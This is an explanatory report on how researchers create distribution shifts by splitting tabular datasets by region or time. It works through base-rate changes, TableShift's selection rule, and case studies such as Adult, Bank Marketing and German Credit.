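# Testing robustness by splitting tabular datasets by place or time, and the base-rate changes this brings

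## What does it mean to create a distribution shift by splitting one table?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a predictive model and the data on which people later use it. A bank may fit a model of loan repayment to its past customers and then apply it in a new country. A hospital may keep using a model fitted to its patients of five years ago. Textbook machine learning methods assume that no such difference exists. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the term "dataset shift", collects work on what happens when this assumption fails. Its example is a spam filter that takes a few years to develop, by which time the spam has changed.

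Newer methods, such as tabular foundation models, still rest on this assumption. These networks are trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues point out in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) that the labelled examples and the cases to predict come from the same process during that advance training, so the models' predictions assume that the two also match in a new table.

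A model is robust if its predictions stay good when the data change, so testing robustness requires two datasets that differ. Researchers who work with tables often create both by splitting one table by a column such as state or month, then training on one part and testing on the other.

### A random split and a split by state

Take eight invented people from a survey. The task is to predict the last column from the others.

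| Person | State | Month | Age | Degree | Out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | January | 34 | yes | no |
| 2 | A | January | 52 | no | yes |
| 3 | A | March | 45 | yes | no |
| 4 | A | June | 29 | yes | no |
| 5 | B | January | 38 | no | yes |
| 6 | B | March | 61 | yes | no |
| 7 | B | June | 26 | no | no |
| 8 | B | June | 47 | no | yes |

A random split ignores the values in the columns. It might set aside persons 2, 4 and 7 for testing and leave the other five for training. With only eight people, the two parts may differ considerably by chance, but with eight thousand they would have almost the same mix of states, ages, degrees and outcomes. The test then measures whether a pattern the model found in some people holds for other people from the same population.

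A split by state puts persons 1 to 4 on one side and persons 5 to 8 on the other. The test now measures whether a pattern found in State A holds in State B, where the model has seen no one. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) calls this setting domain generalization, meaning that the places, hospitals or periods in the test do not occur in training. The split also changes the proportions in the table. The share of people without a degree rises from one in four in State A to three in four in State B, and the share out of work rises from one in four to two in four.

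The *split attribute* is the column whose values decide where a record goes, here the state. The *shifted part* contains the records with the held-out values of that column, and researchers use it only for testing. The *training part* contains the remaining records, from which researchers hold out a random sample for the in-distribution test (a test on data like the training data). In *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (2026), a model predicts whether an American voted, and the Southern states are the held-out values. Of 70,038 records, 37,548 train the model, 4,693 help to choose its settings, 4,694 from the same non-Southern regions form the in-distribution test, and 23,103 Southern records form the shifted part.

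The *shift gap* is a model's score on the shifted part minus its score on held-out records from the training part, so a negative gap means the score dropped. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) defines it this way for accuracy, the share of records that a model classifies correctly. Both scores use records that the model did not see in training, because memorization would otherwise widen the gap.

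Whether to split a table randomly or by place or time depends on the intended use, because test data should resemble the data the model will face. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people with the same table of card transactions. Alice wants to find past frauds for investigators to follow up. Her test cases come from the same historical pool as her training cases, so a random split suits her, and a split by time would make her model look worse than it is. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens. He needs to test on transactions later than all his training data, and a random split would overstate the performance of any model that exploits information from the future. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) similarly says that a random split is good enough for an ordinary test, but that to test under shift, researchers must decide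 how to divide the data and how to characterize the resulting difference.

### Why researchers cut one dataset, and why by place or time

Splitting one table keeps the columns and the definition of the outcome the same in both parts. Collecting a second dataset instead costs money and introduces other differences. Another survey may word the question differently, code education in other categories or count a part-time worker as out of work. If a model then scored worse, nobody could tell whether the place or the questionnaire caused the drop.

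*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) gives the same reasons for re-splitting recordings of road traffic: it requires no new data collection, and it keeps format and quality fixed, so the induced shift is the only variation. This is right about format, but a split by state changes several aspects of the content at once, because labour markets, age structures and laws all differ between states.

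Reusing one table also makes it very easy to create many shifts. *ShapShift* (2026) splits US census data by place (the 50 states and Puerto Rico) and by year (five years). This gives 255 populations and 32,385 possible pairs for each prediction task, of which the experiments sample 50. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses 7,650 source-target pairs of places from three census-based tables.

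A researcher could split a table by any column, but splitting by place or time imitates changes that occur when a model is in use, while splitting by first letter of surname would not. Firms and hospitals use models in regions where they gathered no data, and nearly every model is applied to records later than the ones it was trained on. Yu and colleagues mention recommender systems that are trained on users in the United States and then have to serve other countries. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, list a change of time or place among the main causes of shift, along with biased sampling. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) varies populations by a context column, such as region or source of hospital admission, and splits its temporal data by calendar day or month.

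Splitting a table on one attribute still lets the others vary within each part. In the small table, both parts of the split by state contain June records, so this split tests a change of place with the months mixed, while a split by month would test a change of time with the states mixed.

### What can change between the two parts

Four quantities describe a table with features X and an outcome Y.

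- P(X) is how common each combination of features is: how many people are 45 with a degree, and so on.
- P(Y) is how common each outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome it comes down to one number, the *base rate*, which is the share of records in which the outcome is positive ("yes"). A single group within the table has a base rate too.
- P(Y|X) is how common each outcome is among people with given features, for example the share out of work among those without a degree.
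- P(X|Y) runs the other way. It is how common each combination of features is among people with a given outcome, for example the share without a degree among those out of work.

These quantities are not independent. The base rate is an average of the rates in P(Y|X), weighted by P(X):

P(Y = yes) = Σₓ P(X = x) · P(Y = yes | X = x)

Suppose that the only feature is whether a person has a degree. In State A, 20% of people lack one, and 30% of people without a degree and 5% of people with one are out of work. The base rate is then 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. It depends only on the share of people with a degree, P(X), and the unemployment rate in each group, P(Y|X). If the base rate in State B is 20%, at least one of these must be different. A *base-rate change*, meaning any difference in base rate between the training part and the shifted part, therefore always comes from a change in P(X),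 P(Y|X) or both.

Three versions of State B, all with a base rate of 20%, show how differently this can come about.

| | State A | B: covariate shift | B: conditional shift | B: label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share without a degree | 20% | 60% | 20% | 24% |
| Out of work, among those without a degree | 30% | 30% | 60% | 49% |
| Out of work, among those with a degree | 5% | 5% | 10% | 11% |
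| Without a degree, among those out of work | 60% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Without a degree, among those in work | 16% | 53% | 10% | 16% |
| Base rate | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, more people in State B lack a degree, but the relationship between having a degree and the outcome is the same. Under *conditional shift*, which many writers call concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. In the table, the mix of people is the same but the risk has doubled for everyone.

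Strict *label shift* means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, as in the fourth and fifth rows. It makes most sense when the outcome causes the features. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses pneumonia as an example. During an epidemic, more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms. A patient with a cough is therefore more likely to have pneumonia than before, so P(Y|X) rises. Strict label shift is thus a particular pattern of change in P(X) and P(Y|X), rather than a third source of base-rate change alongside them. It is simpler to describe in terms of P(Y) and P(X|Y).

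The base rate can stay the same even when both sources of shift change. For example, if 60% of State B lacked a degree and every risk were half that of State A, the base rate would still be 10%.

Researchers use "label shift" loosely. *Drift Happens* (2026) and *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) both apply it to any change in P(Y), as do Gardner and colleagues, who acknowledge this in a footnote. Readers have to check whether a writer also means that P(X|Y) stayed fixed or only that the base rate changed.

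Researchers also disagree about how often the pure cases occur. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) were impossible to solve and rarer than the pure types. Gardner and colleagues think almost every real shift is an unknown mixture. For splits by place, Gardner and colleagues' view is safer, because factors missing from the table can differ between states. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, name such unrecorded factors among the causes of a change in P(Y|X). For example, a survey of individuals will rarely record how many local employers are hiring.

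### A predictor that learns nothing

A *majority-class predictor* ignores the features and always predicts the more common outcome in the training part. When trained on State A, where 10% of people are out of work, it predicts "in work" for everyone. It is right for 90% of the held-out people in State A and 80% of people in State B, where 20% are out of work. The shift gap is minus ten percentage points in all three versions of State B.

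The rule learned nothing about people in State A, so its drop in accuracy in State B cannot come from learned patterns that stopped working. Its *true positive rate*, the share of actual positives it classifies correctly, is 0% in both states. Its *true negative rate*, the same share for actual negatives, is 100% in both. Accuracy changes only because the proportion of positives to negatives differs between the states. If the rule is trained in State B and tested in State A instead, its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but this gain is not evidence of robustness. Navarro and colleagues warn that a weak predictor may degrade little because it had little to lose. When accuracy is the score, however, even the weakest predictor can gain or lose ten points depending on which state is used for training.

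Fairness measures compare groups, and splitting a table by place also changes each group's share of the data. *Context matters for fairness* (2022), which divides census data into one table per state, describes racial shares as highly imbalanced across states. Two measures recur in this literature. *Disparate impact* is the rate of positive predictions in the unprivileged group divided by the rate in the privileged group. If a lender's model approves 30% of the unprivileged group and 40% of the privileged group, its disparate impact is 0.75. *Equalized odds* requires true positive rates and false positive rates (the share of actual negatives that the model wrongly classifies as positive) to be equal across groups. The majority-class predictor meets this condition in either state because it gives everyone the same prediction.

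Real models do learn something, so their gaps are harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues report a model of employment that scored 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. These figures alone don't show how much of the nine-point drop comes from a learned relation that doesn't hold in Maryland and how much from a different mix of people. Koh and colleagues raise the same difficulty about any comparison with held-out training data, because the shifted part may be harder. Their example is a model that finds wheat heads in photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out, so even a model trained on those fields would score lower there.

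The model from State A scores ten points lower in both versions of the invented State B. In the covariate-shift version, no rule based on the degree column can beat 80%, and the model has missed nothing. In the conditional-shift version, a rule that answers "out of work" for everyone without a degree would score 84%, but the model could not have learned that rule from State A's data. A lower score on the shifted part therefore doesn't show by itself whether a better rule exists there.

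## How do researchers choose the attribute and the values to hold out?

To split a table by place or time, researchers must decide which column to split on, which of its values to hold out, whether to give the model that column as an input, how to handle incomplete records, and which training records to set aside for comparison. Each decision can change the shift gap.

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced Folktables, a software package that turns US census surveys into prediction tasks. Its data come from the American Community Survey, which about 3.5 million households a year are legally required to answer. The five tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, lives at the same address as a year earlier, has a job, or commutes for more than 20 minutes. Each task covers all 50 states and Puerto Rico for every year from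 2014 to 2018, and users choose their own split.

TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, has predefined splits. It contains 15 tasks with yes-or-no outcomes, using data from surveys, hospitals, schools and lenders. Three of the tasks hold out a region of the United States.

| Task | Outcome to predict | Held-out region | Training records | In-distribution test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
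| Food Stamps | Received food stamps in the past year (low-income adults with a child at home) | East South Central | 629,018 | 78,628 | 48,878 |
| Income | Earns at least $56,000 | New England | 1,264,123 | 158,016 | 75,911 |
| Voting | Voted in the presidential election | The South | 4,159 | 520 | 2,772 |

### From one table to two parts

The split attribute should match a change that will occur when the model is used. Gardner and colleagues split the Food Stamps task by region because individual states run the programme, so a model trained in some states and used in others will be applied under different rules. This split is realistic, but it changes the people and the rules at the same time.

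Splitting on an attribute that predicts the outcome causes a different problem. One TableShift task, about home-equity loans, splits borrowers by an outside company's risk score, with scores above 63 in the training part and lower scores in the shifted part. Because the score is designed to predict missed payments, this split almost guarantees a base-rate change. The outcome is positive for 26% of the in-distribution test records and 57% of the shifted ones. A split by region may also change the base rate, but the choice of column doesn't make that inevitable.

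The choice of held-out values is sometimes obvious. A pollster who needs to forecast the South from data on the rest of the country should hold out the South, which in the Voting task means 16 states and the District of Columbia. In the Food Stamps task, no region is an obvious choice. The survey divides the country into ten regions, counting Puerto Rico, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that holding out any of them might be equally plausible.

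Held-out values can also be too mixed or too few. In a TableShift task about college completion rates, the shifted part combines theological seminaries, schools of art and music, and larger master's universities, among others. This exact mixture seems unlikely to arise in practice. In a task about an online tutoring system, the training part covers about 700 schools and the shifted part only ten. Those ten schools supply 1,906 test records, but they provide only ten cases for estimating how well a model performs at a new school, and a different ten might give a different result.

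The number of values left in training also matters. Some domain generalization methods look for patterns that hold across several training groups, so they need at least two. Holding out people with disabilities leaves only one group, people without disabilities. Ten of TableShift's 15 tasks leave enough groups for these methods.

Next, researchers have to decide whether to keep the split attribute as a feature. If region stays in the Food Stamps table, the usual encoding gives each region its own yes-or-no column. The model can learn an adjustment for each of the nine training regions, but not for the held-out region, East South Central, whose residents have "no" in all nine columns. That combination never occurs in training, so the prediction depends on how the model treats it. Dropping region avoids this problem, although other columns, such as housing costs, may still reveal the region.

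If the split attribute has only one value in the training part, the model can't learn anything from that column. Gardner and colleagues, for example, include race among the predictors in a diabetes task that trains on white non-Hispanic people and tests on everyone else. A decision tree can't use a constant column. In a neural network, training never corrects the weights on columns for groups it hasn't seen, so their arbitrary starting values may affect predictions in the shifted part. If the split attribute is the year, a tree treats every later year like the last one in training, whereas a linear model continues the trend.

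Researchers must also decide how to handle incomplete records. A record with no value for the split attribute can't go into either part, so it has to be dropped. For gaps in other columns, researchers can drop the record, fill in a value, or treat "missing" as its own category. Dropping records can create a base-rate change that doesn't exist in the population. For example, a region might have 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a positive outcome. If half of these 200 left a question blank, but only a tenth of the other 800 did, dropping incomplete records leaves 100 positives and 720 negatives, and the base rate falls from 20% to about 12%. In a neighbouring region that also started at 20% but where everyone answered, the base rate doesn't change.

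When researchers fill in missing values with an average, they should compute it from the training part alone, because an average over the whole table passes information from the shifted part into training. Missing values can also depend on the year. The telephone survey behind the diabetes task asks some questions only every other year, and Gardner and colleagues use only the years in which it asks them. If they had kept every year and split by year, the empty columns would have differed between the two parts for reasons unrelated to health.

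Researchers can also change a task's base rate by deliberately filtering who is included. Ding and colleagues restrict the task of predicting whether someone stayed at the same address to people between 18 and 35, because more than 90% of the general population stays at the same address and the task would otherwise be too easy. After the filter, always giving the more common answer is right for 73.6% of people.

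Finally, researchers hold out a random sample of the training part for the in-distribution test. This sample must be large because any error in its score carries over to the shift gap. The Voting task has only 520 such records. Gardner and colleagues report a gap of −2.6 percentage points for this task, with a standard error of 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −5.7 to +0.6. They require a statistically significant gap for every task, but this interval includes zero.

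Repeated records from one person can also widen the gap. In the tutoring data, each row is one student's attempt at one problem. A random sample of rows would include many students whose other attempts are in the training data, while students at the ten held-out schools have no attempts there. The gap then reflects both new students and new schools. Holding out whole students for the in-distribution test would remove the effect of new students from the gap.

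Researchers also need records for choosing a model's settings. Gardner and colleagues take these from the training part. If they tuned the settings on the held-out region, the test would no longer measure how well the model works in an unfamiliar place.

### Four designs

Researchers can choose one split by hand, hold out each region in turn, test every source-target pair of places, or search for the split with the largest performance gap. The choice affects measured accuracy even for a model that ignores the features. For example, suppose five regions of equal size have base rates of 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 28%. A model that always predicts the majority class, "no", would be 90%, 88%, 86%, 84% and 72% accurate in those regions.

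| Design | Gaps measured | Result for the majority-class predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One hand-picked region | 1 | Between +7.5 and −15 points, depending on the region |
| Each region left out in turn | 5 | Average 0, from +7.5 to −15 |
| Every source-target pair | 20 | Average 0, from +18 to −18 |
| Region with the largest drop | 5, of which 1 kept | −15 |

When researchers rotate through every region, the average drop in accuracy is zero because each region's accuracy counts as often on the training side as on the test side, so the effect of different base rates cancels out. This cancellation is only approximate for real models, which differ depending on where they were trained. When researchers search for the largest drop instead, the effect doesn't cancel, and the predictor's 15-point loss looks like a lack of robustness.

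A hand-picked cut suits a question about one particular move, like the pollster's. It requires training only one model and is easy to explain. But it can't show whether the result is typical, and readers have to trust that the researchers didn't try several cuts and report only the most striking result.

Leaving out one region at a time best matches the situation of a firm that already works in most of the country and wants to expand. With the ten census regions, researchers would train ten models and measure ten gaps. Any two models share most of their training data, so the gaps aren't independent, but researchers can still report their average and spread.

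For one task in one year, Folktables has data from 51 places, which give 51 × 50 = 2,550 pairs of a training place and a different test place. Researchers can score every pair by training only 51 models. Ding and colleagues trained income models on single states and tested each on the 49 others. Accuracy could rise or fall, and they call the results unpredictable, so a design that reports only drops would have hidden the gains.

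The 2,550 pairs provide less evidence than 2,550 independent pairs would, because they reuse the same places. Puerto Rico, for example, is the source in 50 pairs and the target in another 50, so one unusual place can produce 100 unusual gaps. A model trained on a single small state is also narrower than most models in use. It may do badly elsewhere because its training data had few records or little variety, and a national firm wouldn't have that problem. Researchers also can't make the places as small as they like, since the Census Bureau limits geographic detail to protect respondents.

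Searching for the largest gap is a stress test. It finds a case where models struggle, which someone developing a more robust method may need.

### TableShift's selection rule

Gardner and colleagues combined hand-picked splits with a search. If they knew of a realistic split that was likely to hurt performance, they tried it first. To test a split, they trained and tuned two strong tree-based models, XGBoost and LightGBM, and accepted the split if the shift gap was at least one percentage point.

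When a dataset had no obvious split, or several plausible ones, the researchers searched the literature for an attribute likely to shift in real use. They then held out each of its values in turn, trained on the rest, and kept the value or values with the largest performance gap. They repeated this for each dataset until they found a relevant split that produced a gap. For a hospital readmission task, for example, they tried various admission sources and chose the emergency room.

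The Sepsis task shows how the rule can leave out a useful result. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the task is to predict from intensive-care records whether it will begin within the next six hours. The public data come from two hospitals, so the natural test is to train on one and test on the other. Gardner and colleagues tried this split and found no shift gap for the tuned tree models. They split by length of stay instead, putting records from the first 47 hours in intensive care into the training part and later records into the shifted part. This split is realistic too, since a hospital might build a model on short stays and then use it for longer ones. But a common worry about medical models is that they will be less accurate in a new hospital. Here the accuracy held up, and the benchmark's Sepsis score doesn't reflect that.

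However, the result by hospital is weak evidence of robustness. Only 1.2% of the records in the task's in-distribution test set are positive, so a model that always predicts no sepsis is right almost 99% of the time. If sepsis is about equally rare in both hospitals, a model could miss every case in one of them and its accuracy would barely change.

The rule makes sense because Gardner and colleagues value shift benchmarks as a way to measure gaps and track progress towards closing them. On this view, a task without a gap is no use in a benchmark, because no method can show an improvement on it.

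Discarding splits that show no accuracy gap can hide failures, because accuracy can stay the same while a model gets worse at finding positives. Suppose that in State A the base rate is 20%, and a model has a true positive rate of 60% and a true negative rate of 95%. Its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 88%. In State B the base rate is 10%, the true positive rate is 30%, and the true negative rate is 94.4%. Accuracy is again 88%, but the model now misses 70% of the positives instead of 40%. A rule based on accuracy would discard this split. Tasks without a gap can also show whether a robustness method lowers accuracy where there was nothing to fix.

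The larger limitation is selection on the result, which means that researchers see an experiment's outcome before deciding whether to include it. TableShift reports a drop for all 15 tasks, but a task in effect had to show a drop to be included, so this can't be evidence that models usually fail on new populations. Estimating how often an income model loses accuracy in a new region requires the results for all ten regions, including those where accuracy rose.

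The Income task shows how different that picture might be. The reported drop in New England is only 1.25 points. If New England was the worst region in the search, the tree models lost even less in the other nine, or nothing. That would suggest that income models transfer rather well between US regions, at least in accuracy, yet the benchmark lists the task as another example of a shift gap.

Searching for the largest gap also exaggerates it when test samples are small. Suppose that ten regions all have a true drop of 2 points, and that each measurement has a standard error of 1.6 points, as in the Voting task. Chance alone will raise the largest of the ten measured drops to about 4.5 points on average. With a standard error of 0.2 points, as in the much larger Food Stamps task, the largest will average about 2.3 points. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the region on one sample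 and measuring the gap on another.

This selection distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts claims about frequency. Every model faces the same shifted part, so TableShift can show which performs best under shifts that are hard for tree-based models. The selection does put XGBoost and LightGBM at a disadvantage, because it favours places where they do badly. This makes it more convincing that Gardner and colleagues still found nothing that consistently beat the standard tree-based methods.

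### Choices made before the split

Two researchers who apply the same split to a dataset of the same name may have different tables. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 uses of tabular datasets in 142 publications on fairness. One of their case studies is Bank Marketing, a record of calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell long-term deposits. The task is to predict whether the customer subscribed.

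Nine publications in their collection used this dataset. Its original source offers four versions, and the nine publications used two of them, one of which has more columns and slightly fewer records. They also disagreed about which groups to compare. Most chose age, while others chose job or marital status. Those that chose age had three ways of dividing it into two groups, one of which sets people from 25 to 59 against everyone younger or older. Altogether the nine publications produced seven different combinations, and the relative sizes of the groups varied between them. (Simson and colleagues call a group's share of the data its "base rate", which is different from the rate of positive outcomes in the group.)

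To see whether this mattered, Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each of the seven versions and ranked them by performance and by fairness. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of positive predictions that are correct. They measured fairness as the gap between the highest and lowest group true positive rates, a narrower measure than full equalized odds. They compared the rankings between versions using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.75 for performance and 0.04 for fairness. In one run, the second-fairest model in one version was the second-least fair in another.

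These figures don't isolate the effect of group size. Moving an age boundary changes both who is in each group and how many, and some publications compared different attributes. Chance also plays a part, because a true positive rate is calculated only from the positives in each group, and there may be few of them. Simson and colleagues say this is why rankings were steadier on a measure that compares rates of positive predictions, which are calculated from every record. Even so, a researcher who picked the fairest model on one version of Bank Marketing would have learned almost nothing about which was fairest on another.

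Small groups often disappear at this stage. The same study looked at COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores from Florida that has six racial categories. Of the 59 publications that explained their handling of race well enough to reconstruct it, 38 dropped some groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept the data as they were. Only two groups remained in 53 of the 59. If a dropped group lives mainly in a few places, removing it changes some parts of a later geographic split much more than others.

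The definition of the outcome matters in the same way. Ding and colleagues reconstructed UCI Adult, a dataset from a 1994 census survey that hundreds of fairness papers have used. The task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000. About 24% of people earned that much, but only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A lower threshold would have changed every group's base rate, even with the same survey answers. TableShift's Income task and the 2018 Folktables income task both contain 1,664,500 records, but TableShift sets the threshold at $56,000 and Folktables at $50,000, so a gap measured on one needn't match a gap measured on the other.

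Readers often can't check these choices. Among 262 prediction experiments, Simson and colleagues found that half didn't state clearly which features the model used, and for 16% they couldn't reconstruct the outcome. Of all the dataset uses, 39% came with source code. To reproduce a shift gap, another researcher needs the dataset's name and version, the filters, the definitions of the outcome and the groups, the split attribute, and the held-out values, preferably as code.

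## How do group sizes and outcome rates change when a dataset is split?

*An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) reports the group shares and base rates on both sides of a split for seven datasets. The researchers, most of them at IBM, compared several types of model on several qualities, including robustness to shift. They began with eight datasets but left one, on heart disease, unsplit because it has only 303 records. They split each of the others once, on an attribute they chose in advance. Unlike Gardner and colleagues, they didn't require a split to hurt performance, so their results are better evidence of what such splits usually do, although seven datasets is a small number.

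In the table below, arrows point from the training part (including the records for the in-distribution test) to the shifted part. The last column, calculated for this report from the published base rates, shows how many percentage points of accuracy a majority-class predictor gains or loses. In the Bank Marketing data, for example, always answering "no" is right for 88.7% of the training part and 80.2% of the shifted part, a loss of 8.5 points.

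| Dataset and positive outcome | Split attribute: held-out values | Records | Group share | Base rate | Base rate by group | Majority-class accuracy (arithmetic on published rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDA: mortgage approved | State: 11 in the Northeast | 929,825 → 189,806 | White 93.8% → 92.7% | 93.6% → 93.8% | White 94.1% → 94.4%; Black 85.7% → 86.4% | +0.2 |
| Mexico: household is poor | Area: rural | 44,672 → 25,633 | Young 53.2% → 52.5% | 34.9% → 36.6% | Young 39.5% → 41.4%; old 29.7% → 31.3% | −1.7 |
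| Adult: income above $50,000 | Native country: outside the US | 41,292 → 3,930 | Non-white 12.0% → 35.0% | 25.3% → 19.3% | White 26.9% → 17.4%; non-white 13.9% → 23.0% | +6.0 |
| Bank Marketing: took out a deposit | Month of last contact: September to December | 25,698 → 4,790 | Under 25: 3% → 2% | 11.33% → 19.79% | Under 25: 18.75% → 57.3%; older 11.1% → 19.02% | −8.5 |
| Financial Inclusion in Africa: has a bank account | Country: Uganda | 21,423 → 2,101 | Men 41.7% → 34.1% | 14.6% → 8.6% | Men 19.5% → 11.7%; women 11.1% → 7.0% | +6.0 |
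| MEPS: high medical spending | Survey panel: began in 2015 | 8,136 → 8,737 | White 64.1% → 67.9% | 9% → 10% | White 10.27% → 11.37%; Black 6.79% → 7.2% | −1 |
| German Credit: good credit | Foreign worker: "no", as labelled | 963 → 37 | Men 68.5% → 81.1% | 69.3% → 89.2% | Men 71.4% → 93.3%; women 64.7% → 71.4% | +19.9 |

The mortgage split hardly changes the proportions. The table holds more than 1.1 million loan applications from 2018, which US lenders reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Singh and colleagues kept only White and Black applicants, and for both groups the approval rate in the states from Delaware to Maine is within 0.7 percentage points of the rate elsewhere. If a model that predicts approvals lost several points of accuracy in the Northeast, the base rate could not explain the loss. The two regions may still differ in incomes, house prices and reasons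 for refusal, with effects on the approval rate that cancel out.

Bank Marketing changes much more. The share of customers who took out a deposit is three quarters higher in the shifted part than in the training part. The month given for each customer is that of the bank's last contact with them, so some of the rise may reflect whom the bank chose to call.

The majority-class predictor's accuracy rises in four of the seven datasets and falls in three, so researchers can't assume that holding out a place or period will lower it.

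A random split of the Africa data shows how much of this is due to splitting by country. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses the same 23,524 records but sets aside a random fifth for testing, chosen to match the overall outcome rate. In that test set, 14.07% of people have an account, against 14.08% in the whole table. The split did not match the share of women, but it is still similar, at 59.3% in the test set and about 59.0% overall. In the split by country, women make up 58.3% of the training part and 65.9% of the shifted part.

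*Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift* (2023) splits some of the same datasets on other columns and finds similar changes. It divides Adult by age, education and race, and the share of high earners is lower in the shifted parts. Its splits of COMPAS, the criminal risk data from Florida, also give less balanced test sets than a random split. It splits German Credit on two columns at once. In one version, the training part has people with an up-to-date credit history and less than four years in their job, and the shifted part has long-term employees with unpaid credit. Columns such as education and credit history predict the outcome, as the risk score does in TableShift's home-equity task, so splitting on them can be expected to change the base rate.

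### Different groups, or different rates within groups

In the Africa data, men are more likely than women to have an account, and Uganda has a smaller share of men than the other three countries. If men and women in Uganda had accounts at the same rates as those elsewhere, the base rate would fall only from 14.6% to 14.0%. It falls to 8.6%, almost entirely because both men and women in Uganda have lower account rates.

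The size of this fall also depends on Kenya being in the training set. A model in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* predicted that people in Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda would have accounts at 19% to 29% of the rate for Kenyans. A fixed cut-off tends to exaggerate such differences, but Kenya's rate is still clearly higher. Holding out Kenya instead of Uganda would probably have produced a larger base-rate change in the opposite direction.

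In Adult, the racial gap in income reverses. In the training part, 26.9% of white people and 13.9% of non-white people earn more than $50,000. In the shifted part, the figures are 17.4% and 23.0%. The shifted part has about 2,560 white people and 1,370 non-white people, so its gap of 5.6 points is roughly four times its standard error and isn't due to chance.

The reversal makes it impossible to say how much of the drop in the base rate, from 25.3% to 19.3%, comes from the change in racial mix. Suppose that the mix changes first and the income rates stay as they were in the training part:

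0.65 × 26.9% + 0.35 × 13.9% = 22.4%

On this calculation, the larger non-white share lowers the base rate by about three points, which is half of the total. Now suppose that the income rates change first and the mix stays the same:

0.88 × 17.4% + 0.12 × 23.0% = 18.1%

The base rate is now too low, and the larger non-white share raises it by a little over one point, to 19.3%. The same change in group sizes lowers the base rate in one calculation and raises it in the other, and both calculations are correct. A statement such as "half of the change is due to demographics" is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies whose income rates are held fixed.

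The reversal probably occurs because "non-white" describes different people in the two parts. *Census Income* (1996), the dataset's entry in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, lists five races: White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other. It has no Hispanic category, so many immigrants from Mexico and El Salvador may count as white, while immigrants from India, Taiwan and the Philippines count as non-white. Among people born in the United States, the non-white group is mostly Black. Merging the four non-white races into one group hides this difference.

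For a model that uses race as a feature, the relation between race and income is now reversed. This doesn't establish a conditional shift, because education and occupation could explain why non-white immigrants earn more than white ones. A model that has both columns might still predict well.

### What the split attributes record

The Adult split separates people by the native-country column, which records where they were born. Everyone in the data was living in the United States when they answered a household survey, so the split does not test a model in other countries. Several sources confirm that the column means birthplace. When Ding and colleagues reconstructed the dataset from the original survey, the column matched the variable for nativity. IPUMS, which supplied their survey data, describes its country variable as recording whether people were born in the United States and, if not,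 in which country. In UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)*, a related dataset, the equivalent field is called "country of birth self".

The split therefore tests whether a model trained on US-born residents works for residents born elsewhere. The shifted part includes someone who arrived at age two and went to American schools. It also includes people born in Puerto Rico, Guam and the US Virgin Islands, because the dataset lists those places separately from the United States.

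Some immigrants are missing from the data because Singh and colleagues dropped 3,620 Adult records with missing values. Ding and colleagues found that the dataset marks people born in Russia and Guyana as having an unknown birthplace, so this step removed them. IPUMS notes that the 1994 survey had only 41 birthplace categories and put all other answers under "Other", while the 1995 survey added countries in the Middle East, Africa and Oceania. Adult has no "Other" value for birthplace, so immigrants from many of those countries are probably also marked as unknown and may have been dropped too. The 3,930 people in the shifted part are therefore an incomplete sample of immigrants, and the 19.3% base rate applies only to them.

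German Credit has a more serious labelling problem. The data describe 1,000 people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. Singh and colleagues followed the original documentation, which lists 963 of them as foreign workers, and held out the other 37. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, reports that these labels are reversed, which means the 37 were the foreign workers. Grömping corrected the error in a new release of the data, *South German Credit* (2019), in the UCI Machine Learning Repository.

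With the correct coding, the 37 held-out people are the foreign workers, so the split tests a model trained on local borrowers and then applied to foreign workers, as a German bank might well have done. The study describes the reverse, with a model trained on foreign workers and applied to locals. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* says that the coding error has no effect on numerical results. That is true of the scores here, but any conclusion about which group the model performs poorly on would be about the wrong group.

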